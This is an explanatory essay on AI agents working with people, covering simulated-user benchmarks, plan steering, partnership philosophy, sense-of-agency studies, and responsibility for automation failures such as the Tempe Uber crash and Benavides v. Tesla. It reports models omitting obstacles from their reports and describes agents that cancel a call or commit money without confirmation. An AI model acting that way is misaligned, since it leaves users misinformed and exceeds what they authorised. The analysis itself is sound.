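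The other rows suggest that the best time to involve someone depends on what information is missing. Telling the agent about a hidden requirement helps most before it starts, while competing requirements may become clear only when people see a draft. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the figures in the last row are all multiples of one ninth, so using all three channels instead of feedback alone probably solved just one more task.

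### Simulated users

With a simulated user, researchers can repeat the same conversation hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, which would be slow and expensive with people. But the results depend on the kind of person they simulate. When Wu and colleagues changed only the simulated person's manner, the success rate in bargaining varied by 63 points, while the share of steps the person took hardly changed.

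In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4.1 played the person and also judged the results. The two agents that gained most from partnership were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini. They may have been better at using help, but a model may also work better with a copy of itself. Wu and colleagues tried other models in the person's role, but only on a subset of the tasks.

Simulated users also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations from τ²-bench and found errors by the simulated customer in 8 of 50 telecom conversations, three of them serious enough to make the task impossible. The error rates were 40% in the retail part and 47% in the airline part, where the customer has no tools. The tools seem to have helped by letting the simulated customer read the phone's state instead of inventing it.

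Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, cite research by Seshadri and colleagues in which the same agent's success rate on retail tasks went from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed. They also cite evidence from Zhou and colleagues that many simulated users are too cooperative, which makes agents look better than they would with people. The choice of simulated customer also affected one of Yang and Shi's own results. They compared a single agent with a team of three over about 7,950 simulated conversations, and the team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons. The remaining comparison was a tie, but the team won it by 10 points with τ²-bench's default simulated customer.

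Chance can produce large gaps too. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports an 18-point difference on the retail tasks, but the difference didn't recur when the test was repeated with a different random seed. GPT-4.1's drop in the telecom test was also 18 points, but chance is a less likely explanation there because Barres and colleagues ran each task four times and a second model fell by even more.

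Tests with simulated users are most convincing when they expose a failure that doesn't depend on the user's personality, such as an agent changing a booking without approval. They are much weaker evidence of how often real people would misunderstand an instruction, ignore a question or approve something because they are tired.

### People steering a plan

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 13 people at an industrial research lab repair faulty plans. Each plan was a diagram of steps for specialised agents, such as one for web search and one for arithmetic. Participants could edit the diagram by hand or describe a change and have a language model rewrite the whole plan. In one of two sessions, they could also select a few steps and ask the model to rewrite only those, or use automatic tools to merge and split steps.

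The plans were slightly better without the extra options, contrary to what He and colleagues expected, though the options did save effort. People mostly combined methods, describing a broad change in words and then correcting details by hand. Of their 178 written messages, 169 told the model what to do, and the other nine described a problem and left the model to find the solution. Participants gave orders much more often than they negotiated, which may have been reasonable when they could see the fault and knew how to fix it.

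Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running it, while the others ran it early and used the failures as a guide. As the sessions went on, participants trusted the automatic tools more and checked results less. By the end, some accepted plausible answers without verifying them, which He and colleagues attribute to fatigue. The study visits lasted 70 to 171 minutes.

Thirteen volunteers from one lab are too few to show how common this is. But they all used language models at least daily, and most said they habitually checked the output. If their checking declined within an afternoon, a designer shouldn't count on a busier or less experienced user to keep checking for a week.

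He and colleagues also tested how well the model could repair plans, using 1,150 deliberately damaged plans with written repair instructions. On the arithmetic plans, rewriting the whole plan led to the correct final answer 84% of the time. The rate fell to 66% when the model saw the whole plan but could rewrite only selected steps, and to about 55% when it saw only those steps. When a step was missing, the model got the right answer 86% of the time if it rewrote the whole plan but only 13% if it saw just the selected steps, probably because it couldn't tell how the new step should connect to steps it couldn't see.

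Participants had compared a full rewrite to "rolling a dice" because it might spoil parts of the plan that already worked. In the benchmark, however, full rewrites left an average of at least 97% of the steps that were not supposed to change intact for every type of repair. The instructions may explain some of this contrast, because those for full rewrites named the exact steps to change, and people in a hurry are rarely so precise.

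An agent can also mistake a correction during the work for a new task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's earlier models sometimes treated a steering message as a new goal and lost sight of the original request or earlier limits. When the man says "actually, make it Wednesday", he still wants the assistant to leave the client call alone. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of the whole task.

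### Obstacles that go unreported

A user who has stopped checking an agent's work relies on the agent to report what went wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

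Suppose the client has sent the man a list of possible times, and the assistant can't open the attachment. It picks a time that looks free in his calendar and tells him that Tuesday is sorted out. He could have opened the file himself in a minute, but he doesn't know there was a problem and will find out when the client doesn't join the call. The assistant hasn't exceeded its permission, and its report may contain nothing false, but it has broken the duty to tell that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes derived for two drivers in a convoy.

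OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle but don't reliably do so by default. A designer could require every final report to list what the agent couldn't open, find or confirm, and what it did instead.

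## Is the agent a partner or a tool?

Suppose the man with the busy week tells his assistant to move Tuesday's client call to Thursday morning. The assistant replies that this client has already had to reschedule twice, and that Thursday morning is the last long gap before the report is due. It proposes keeping the call on Tuesday and moving the budget meeting to Wednesday afternoon. He thinks it over and agrees.

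A good colleague could have written the same reply, but a spellchecker also objects to what people write and suggests alternatives, and nobody calls it a partner. Robotics researchers freely use words such as "collaborator", "teammate" and "partner" for machines, often without defining them. Philosophers disagree about which of these words, if any, fits the assistant.

### Weak partners

Some philosophers sort interactions by whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people foresaw everything the machine might do. In coordination, each side has its own goal and adjusts to the other. For example, a virus scanner might run only when half the computer's memory is free, and ask the user for more memory when it finds a suspicious file. In collaboration, the two share a goal set by the person, and the machine stays within a range of behaviour its designers worked out in advance.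 In cooperation, they also share a goal set by the person, but the machine can do things nobody anticipated.

These philosophers illustrate cooperation with an imagined solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. It keeps to winding routes through the shade of a mountain, which looks like a mistake. When the scientists try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that the sunny route is worse, and they let it carry on. Months later, its data reveal unknown energy fields and show that the sunlit ground would have drained its power. The scientists couldn't have made this discovery without the rover, even though the rover doesn't understand it.

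Social partnership, the kind people have with each other, requires more. Partners must be able to treat each other as ends in themselves, in Kant's phrase, and not only as means. They needn't always do so, since people do betray their partners, but only someone who had a right to expect better can be betrayed. A partner needn't be a fully rational adult, since people also work in partnership with children and farm animals. On this view, though, feeling that a machine is a social partner doesn't make it one. The machine would have to be capable of being an end in itself, and these philosophers doubt that anything without conscious experience could be.

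By these definitions, the assistant's reply is cooperation, because nobody at the company wrote a rule about this client or this report. The assistant is therefore a partner in a weak sense, but it is still a tool because it serves purposes that people have set. The distinction between collaboration and cooperation matters less to the man than to the philosophers, because he can't tell which one he is getting. If a programmer had written a rule to flag any client who has rescheduled twice, the same reply might count as collaboration.

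### Is the machine only simulating?

Most robotics research on joint action starts from Bratman, whose conditions for acting together concern what each party intends and knows. A program can represent that kind of content. It is less clear how to program Searle's we-intention or Gilbert's joint commitment. Critics think this is because both require a subject with experiences, and that a machine can therefore only copy the outward signs of a promise.

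The philosopher Thomas Szanto, drawing on Edmund Husserl, sets a stricter condition. People who share an intention must be able to experience each other as conscious. A robot that measures the air temperature, tracks a man's face and infers that he is thirsty doesn't meet this condition. Neither does the assistant. It might notice that the man was sending emails at two in the morning and suggest an easier Wednesday, but this would not be empathy in Szanto's sense.

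The argument from experience is more convincing about empathy than about commitment. If Carl says "yes, let's" to painting the house, most people would hold him to it, whatever he was feeling at the time. According to Gilbert, Ruth could then rebuke him for leaving, and he could rebuke her if she left. The man can complain to the company if the assistant drops his client call, but it would be odd for the assistant to complain that he had cancelled the call without its consent. So the assistant may have no part in the practice of owing and being owed, and consciousness alone wouldn't give it one, since cats are presumably conscious and people don't make joint commitments with them.

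The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues, on more practical grounds, that calling machines teammates misleads people about what computers can do, and that designers should build powerful tools that people control. By this standard, the assistant's objection is a feature, and a good one if it helps the man plan his week and he can easily overrule it.

### Joint action with an unequal partner

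In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby reject two common reasons for thinking that machines can't act jointly with people. One comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that acting intentionally takes a web of connected beliefs. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee, for example, has to understand what pouring is and that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals take part in joint activities without such a web, and that children seem to acquire it gradually. The other comes from Searle, who regards mental states as biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby answer that biology may be only one way to achieve agency.

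Strasser and Wilby take another obstacle more seriously. Bratman requires both parties to intend the goal, so two cooks making hollandaise aren't truly collaborating if one is doing it at gunpoint. A machine gets its goal from a designer or user, and it isn't clear that it intends any goal at all. Strasser and Wilby therefore defend a minimal, unequal form of joint action, which requires far less of the machine than of the person.

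They also propose a way of thinking about such machines called the AI-stance. Daniel Dennett had described three stances for predicting how something will behave, based on its physical make-up, what it was designed to do, or what it believes and wants. Someone who takes the AI-stance treats the machine as fully rational about means but doesn't expect it to evaluate ends.

This fits only part of the assistant's reply. Moving the budget meeting is a better means to a workable week, but the reply also weighed one of the man's ends against another. A language model can easily go further and ask whether he needs the budget meeting at all. Strasser and Wilby's 2023 description of machines as "completely silent" about ends no longer fits how assistants behave. They thought this change would take artificial general intelligence. They could still argue that the assistant is discussing the man's ends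 and has none that it chose for itself.

Dennett had a different test for when a machine stops being a tool. Strasser and Wilby quote him on Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If Watson could ever enter fully into the human practice of giving and evaluating reasons, he wrote, "it will cease to be merely a tool and become a colleague". The assistant gave the man two good reasons, but one exchange can't show whether it takes part fully in that practice. It would help to know whether it drops a bad reason when he rebuts it and keeps a good one when he is merely annoyed.

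Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, look for something between using a tool and dealing with a person, and discuss the possibility that future language models might be junior participants in unequal joint actions. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, explains that an exchange is quasi-social when it draws on the person's social skills and the machine has features that make this more than a metaphor. The man gave an instruction, considered an objection and changed his mind, as he might with a person. This was neither pointless nor make-believe, because the assistant responded to what he had said.

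Strasser's minimal joint action requires some agency on both sides, an ability to anticipate what the other will do, an exchange of information and a minimal sense of commitment. In the most minimal case, only the human has the sense of commitment. This makes the concept easy to apply to machines but also weakens it. If the human's commitment is enough for both, the action is joint only because the agent anticipates and responds to the human, and a sceptic could call such an agent a very responsive tool.

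Strasser acknowledges that adding a category between tools and people also creates two boundaries to argue over instead of one. She suggests a gradual scale from using tools, through social interaction with machines, animals and infants, to interaction between adults.

### Commitment, responsiveness and support

In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) organises advice for designers around three features of collaboration taken from Bratman: commitment to the joint activity, mutual responsiveness and commitment to mutual support. This makes it possible to ask about each part of a partnership separately. Cila aims to identify what agents need to work well with people, and doesn't think agents should imitate human collaboration in every respect.

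Cila describes two flatmates, John and Bob, cleaning their living room. John wants a clean home and Bob hopes to find a lost earphone, but both are committed to cleaning until the room is done and will make a new plan if something goes wrong. An assistant can functionally do the same by keeping the client call on its list until the client confirms, booking nothing over it, and trying again if an email bounces. Cila therefore treats agreeing on a code of conduct and dividing up the tasks as the groundwork for commitment.

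John would owe Bob an explanation if he walked out halfway through, but the assistant seems to have no such obligation. If the company replaces the assistant's model on Wednesday night, the new model may continue with the same list on Thursday, but it would be strange to say that the old model had broken a promise or that the new one had inherited one.

Machines can probably go furthest with mutual responsiveness. Bob starts filling the mop bucket when he sees that John has nearly finished vacuuming. If John vacuumed before work and Bob mopped in the evening, they would have coordinated their plans but not responded to each other as they worked. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and thinks full collaboration takes more. People often use an assistant this way, giving it instructions in the morning and reading the results at night. An assistant is more responsive when it raises an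 objection while its user is still planning, or when it adjusts to people's edits on a shared canvas, as the design agent CLEO did.

Mutual support means being ready to help the other do their part. Bob might lift the sofa so that John can vacuum underneath it. Similarly, the assistant can offer to draft a message to the budget team, and the man can open an attachment that it can't read. John may lose an hour of his evening if he helps Bob clean the windows, whereas the assistant gives up no free time. Its help could still satisfy the condition, even if the man has less reason to be grateful for it, because collaboration doesn't depend on sacrifice. Bratman allows that some people will help only when it is very little trouble to them.

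### What people feel when they act with a machine

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. When two people move a heavy couch, each can feel "I moved my end", but they can also have a shared sense that they moved it together, as Loehr (2022) explains in *The sense of agency in joint action*. Researchers often measure the sense of agency indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the effect.

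A machine's appearance can influence people's sense of agency when they work with it. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people did a joint reaction task with another person, a humanoid robot or a bare motor. When the partner was the motor, their sense of agency dropped sharply for both their own actions and the motor's.

People's beliefs about a robot can also affect whether they feel they are acting jointly with it. *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of people acting with iCub, a humanoid robot. Participants had a sense of joint agency when the researchers presented iCub as an intentional agent, but not when they presented it as a mechanical artefact. Brain recordings suggested that people who had this sense could predict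 the effects of iCub's actions about as accurately as the effects of their own. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022) links the belief that a robot is intentional to a feeling of agency over things the robot did by itself.

A later paper, *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency*, complicates this result. Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026) had a person control the robot, so that it moved exactly as a human would. They told participants the truth in one session and said in another that the robot was pre-programmed. In both sessions, participants' time estimates and brain responses were similar for their own actions and the robot's, as they were with a human partner. Human-like movement may therefore be enough to create a sense of joint agency, whatever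 people believe about the robot. But Navare and colleagues infer this from finding no difference, which is weaker evidence than finding one. An exploratory analysis also suggested that people disengaged from the task earlier with the robot than with a person.

Working with something that seems to be an agent can also make people feel less in control. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, found that a robot reduced people's sense of agency about as much as a human partner did. A passive air pump with the same influence on the task didn't reduce it.

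Different measures of people's sense of agency can give opposite results. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment with a virtual character called Bobby. When Bobby could act, people said they felt less control, but their time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency. When Bobby only watched, neither measure changed. Le et al. (2026) study a related situation, "interfered agency", in which another agent can act independently but isn't acting jointly with the person. A change in people's sense of control is poor evidence of a partnership if another agent can cause it without any joint action.

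Conflict also affects the sense of agency, at least between people. In *Me and we* (van der Wel, 2015), 48 pairs of students moved a dot on a screen to one of two targets. One student controlled its sideways movement and the other its vertical movement. Partners couldn't talk, and each privately chose a target before starting.

Sometimes the positions of the targets let only one student determine where the dot ended up, though the other still had to move it up or across. Being the follower made no significant difference to how much control students felt, but they felt less control when the two had chosen different targets.

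In other trials, both students could influence the choice. If they chose opposite targets, they had to settle the conflict with their joysticks. Students who lost kept some sense of agency, but rated their control about 1.5 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, than students who had agreed from the start. The winners felt as much in control as students who had agreed, but rated the performance slightly lower.

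The study involved no machines, but if its findings also apply to them, how the assistant disagrees will matter. If it objects before the meeting has been moved, the man can choose between two plans. If it kept moving the meeting back while he was dragging it across the calendar, their disagreement would resemble the fight over the dot. Van der Wel suggests establishing roles in advance when one party is likely to have more say than the other.

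### Why the feeling doesn't settle the question

In the 2024 study, participants worked with the iCub robot both when the researchers called it an intentional agent and when they called it a mechanical artefact. A description can change how people feel about a robot without making it any more able to commit itself or care about the result. In the 2026 study, some people believed they were acting with a program when a person was controlling the robot. In both studies, people's feelings about the robot depended on cues that can be present with or without a real partner.

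The feeling isn't a reliable guide to control either. Wen and colleagues describe a game in which people moved a dot with delayed controls. Players felt more in control when software ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. Another research group found the same effect even when players knew about the help. In a difficult task, the feeling seems to depend more on success than on whether the machine obeyed. The man might feel that he and the assistant planned the week together because it went well, even if the assistant had ignored several of his instructions.

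People can form much stronger attachments than these experiments produce. Strasser mentions Akihiko Kondo, who in 2018 married a hologram of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, and users of the companion app Replika, who in 2023, after an update, felt as if they had lost their best friend. The users' distress was real, and companies should consider it before changing such a product, but it doesn't show that the software was committed to them.

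The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that how a robot appears to a person is what matters in their relationship. This is a plausible way to explain why someone feels comforted or why an update hurts, but a much less plausible way to predict what the other party will do. The man's impression of the assistant won't determine whether it keeps Friday evening free for the concert.

The absence of the feeling proves just as little. The man could find a plain text assistant cold and still work very well with it, because it might track his goals and adjust to his changes far better than a humanoid robot that moves convincingly.

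### Where the answer makes a difference

Whether the assistant is a partner affects how the man should treat its objections. If a colleague wanted the budget meeting on Wednesday, he might agree because he got his way last time, or because she would have to attend. The assistant doesn't need a turn at getting its way and won't attend the meeting, so he should judge its objection by the reasons it gives, such as the client's patience and the time left for the report. Bargaining with automation as an equal may work well, as Rothfus and colleagues found, but that doesn't mean a driver owes the software a fair share of the route.

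Whether the assistant is a partner or a tool also affects what the man should base his trust on. People trust a friend partly because they expect the friend's goodwill to hold in situations they have never discussed, but they rely on a tool because it has worked before. The man can infer little from the assistant's good record with meetings about how it would handle a medical appointment for his daughter, and even less from its friendly tone. Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate" is strongest here, because the word encourages people to expect goodwill when they should be checking performance.

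Designers must decide how much to encourage a feeling of partnership. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that people who lose their sense of agency may disengage from a task and become less willing to accept the system. They propose restoring it by explaining the system's decisions. They also note that an illusion of control could keep people engaged, but creating one raises ethical questions. An assistant that says "we decided" after choosing alone creates this illusion, and the user may not realise there is a decision they should check.

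The difference would be much greater if a machine had experiences. People might then wrong it by treating it only as a means, and they would have to ask what they owed it for its work. Even the philosophers who deny that today's machines can be social partners leave this open for future ones.

Whether the agent is a partner or a tool makes no difference to much of its everyday design. A junior partner and a sophisticated calendar should both tell the man when they can't open the client's attachment, ask before cancelling anything, show him what has changed and let him undo it. Calling the assistant a partner also wouldn't settle who has to answer to the client if the new plan goes wrong.

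## Who answers for the outcome when a decision has been transferred?

Suppose a man tells his software assistant to sort out his Tuesday schedule, then boards a train with no phone signal. The assistant cancels a client call to make room for a budget meeting, and the client takes her business elsewhere. The man never decided to cancel the call, and the engineers who built the assistant knew nothing about the client. The assistant made the decision, but it has no money to pay compensation, and a reprimand would mean nothing to it.

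### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines will produce more and more cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. The manual can be unwritten when how something works is common knowledge, as with a candle. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is therefore solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

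No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and couldn't have removed all such errors beforehand, because the lift learns by trial and error.

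Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame. He doubts that people will give up such machines, and often nobody can check their work. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if an expert could check every result.

In a footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. The two points seem more closely related than he suggests. Even if a company can't predict which mistakes its lift will make, it knows the lift will make some, and it could program the lift to send a car to anyone who has waited five minutes.

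When something goes wrong, people also want more than someone to blame. Philosophers have since distinguished blame from being able to explain what happened, the duty of public bodies to account for their decisions, and the duty to prevent harm. Insurance could compensate the man for his lost client, but it wouldn't explain the cancellation or prevent another one.

### The person in charge

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that arguments of this kind treat machines as more independent than they are. Unpredictability alone doesn't remove responsibility. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though they couldn't have predicted it.

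Nyholm thinks an automated car has a limited kind of agency because it pursues a destination and follows traffic rules. But people choose the destination and the rules, and can stop the car or change its software. He compares the car to a small child raking leaves because a parent asked, while the parent watches. The two are collaborating, even if the child does most of the work. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, and the child holds the gun, the adult is still the one to blame.

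Nyholm thinks the hard question is usually which person is responsible, and he contrasts two crashes from 2016. Google accepted some of the responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus. After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's answer makes sense if the driver is actively supervising the car and would take over when necessary. If the manufacturer monitors how its cars perform and updates them as it sees fit, more of the responsibility lies with its engineers.

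Nyholm suggests asking who is supervising the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. For the cancelled call, these questions have different answers. The man set the goal, but he was on a train and couldn't observe or stop the assistant. The company decided whether the assistant could cancel a call without asking. Nyholm doesn't try to settle how to divide responsibility in cases like this, and he accepts that real gaps in responsibility could open if people lost control of their machines altogether.

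Some critics argue that a machine that can't be a responsible agent can't be a collaborator either, and that people are responsible for it as they are for any instrument they use. Nyholm's main conclusion would hold even if these critics were right, since people would still be responsible. A more practical difficulty is that someone can have the title of supervisor without the information or time to supervise.

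### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge they used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged. Early headlines nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning error by the operators and not by the people who designed the control room.

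Elish finds the same pattern in the American news coverage of Air France 447, which concentrated on the pilots. She traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned by that standard.

Not every accident with automation creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already implicated the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is public from the start and they seem to have had a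 chance to prevent it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last few seconds:

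| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back the brakes |
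| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard, so that a false alarm had time to clear and the operator had time to take over if the danger was real. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent a crash, not just to reduce the impact. In this case, it was too late to prevent the crash by the time the second had passed.

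The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB lists Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

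Uber contributed substantially to the crash. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash, because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. It had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the camera footage of what they did. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met people crossing there. The failure was foreseeable, so it isn't the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described.

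The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal blame. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish had expected something like this. She quotes Tempe's police chief, who said shortly after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault and wouldn't rule out charges against the operator. But Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits the case only in part, because it describes a person with little real control. This operator's job was to watch the road, and she could probably have saved Herzberg by doing so.

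The operator's control depended on her having watched the road before the emergency. The software in effect left the emergency to her 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop even with full braking. The NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of monitoring automation, and Uber had done little to prevent them. The operator deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person to receive a criminal penalty for a failure that others had helped to cause.

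### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of meaningful control that covers more than the person at the controls. They based it on an account of control by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom Matthias also cites, but their conclusion is less pessimistic than his. They argue that people can have meaningful control over a machine without steering it or predicting its every move, as long as the machine meets two conditions.

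The tracking condition requires the system, which includes the people and organisations around the machine, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

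Both conditions can be applied to the handover in Tempe. The most important reason for the car to stop was that a person was in its way. The software couldn't track this reason properly, because it never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It did respond to another reason, the need to avoid braking hard for false alarms. An attentive operator would have made the system as a whole responsive to the pedestrian, but the operator would have had to act before the software left the emergency to her.

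Tracing gives a more mixed result. Uber's engineers had designed the software to hold back the brakes. The operator had enough training and experience to know that she had to watch the road. But the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised how easily people stop paying attention when they monitor automation. No one in the NTSB's account seems to have understood both what the software would leave to the operator and how likely she was to miss it.

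Uber's later changes addressed both conditions. The company improved tracking by changing the software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks and to retain an object's earlier positions. It phased out the delay in emergency braking and kept the Volvo's own system on. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, so that someone would notice if the person meant to be in control stopped watching.

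The two conditions help show where control failed and who could have prevented it, but they don't determine how much responsibility each person or company should bear, which a court often has to decide.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

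Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. It added $200 million in punitive damages.

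The jury therefore accepted that a driver who is supposed to supervise a car bears most of the responsibility when he stops watching, but not that his failure cleared the manufacturer. The criminal case over the Tempe crash, by contrast, produced a penalty for the operator and none for Uber. This is partly because a civil jury can divide fault by percentages, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty.

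Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported Tesla's request to the trial judge. Judge Beth Bloom refused it in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which had not ruled as of August 2026.

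Several groups have backed Tesla's appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) that the verdict would give carmakers a duty to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

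### Where the shared plan broke down

In a car crash, it is usually clear what the machine did wrong. A language-model agent may take dozens of steps between an instruction and the harm, and any of them might be where it went wrong. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's conditions for acting together to find that step. Yao doesn't think today's agents share intentions with people, but they create a "functional illusion" of a shared plan by adjusting to feedback, dividing goals into steps and keeping track of earlier messages. Users then check less, which is dangerous when the agent does something that was never part of the plan they thought they shared.

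Yao sorts cases by which part of the apparent cooperation failed:

| What happened | What failed | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. It agreed overnight to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | The subplans: he chose the goal, but not this way of reaching it | The developer or the company that deployed the agent, if it could make such commitments without confirmation; also the user, if he knowingly gave it a free hand |
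| Lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented | Common knowledge: the lawyers didn't know where the citations came from | The lawyers, if the software warned them to check; the developer may share liability if it presented the cases as real |
| A companion chatbot drifted into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves | Every condition: nobody had set or accepted this goal | The developer |

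For the first type of case, Yao borrows the rule that someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The last type resembles what lawyers call a frolic, in which an employee abandons the job for his own purposes and the employer is no longer liable for him. Ordinary product law applies when a person uses software as a simple tool and controls each step.

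Courts would find the critical step in the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's actions. They would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of recorded steps linked that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission, and whether it took a high-risk action without confirmation.

In the case of the cancelled call, the man set the goal of sorting out Tuesday, and cancelling was a means to it. He probably thought the plan was to reschedule one of the appointments. The assistant departed from that plan when it cancelled on a client without asking. The log might record that he had given it access to his calendar, but giving access doesn't amount to agreement. Under Yao's rules, much of the liability would therefore fall on the company, unless he had knowingly allowed the assistant to cancel anything.

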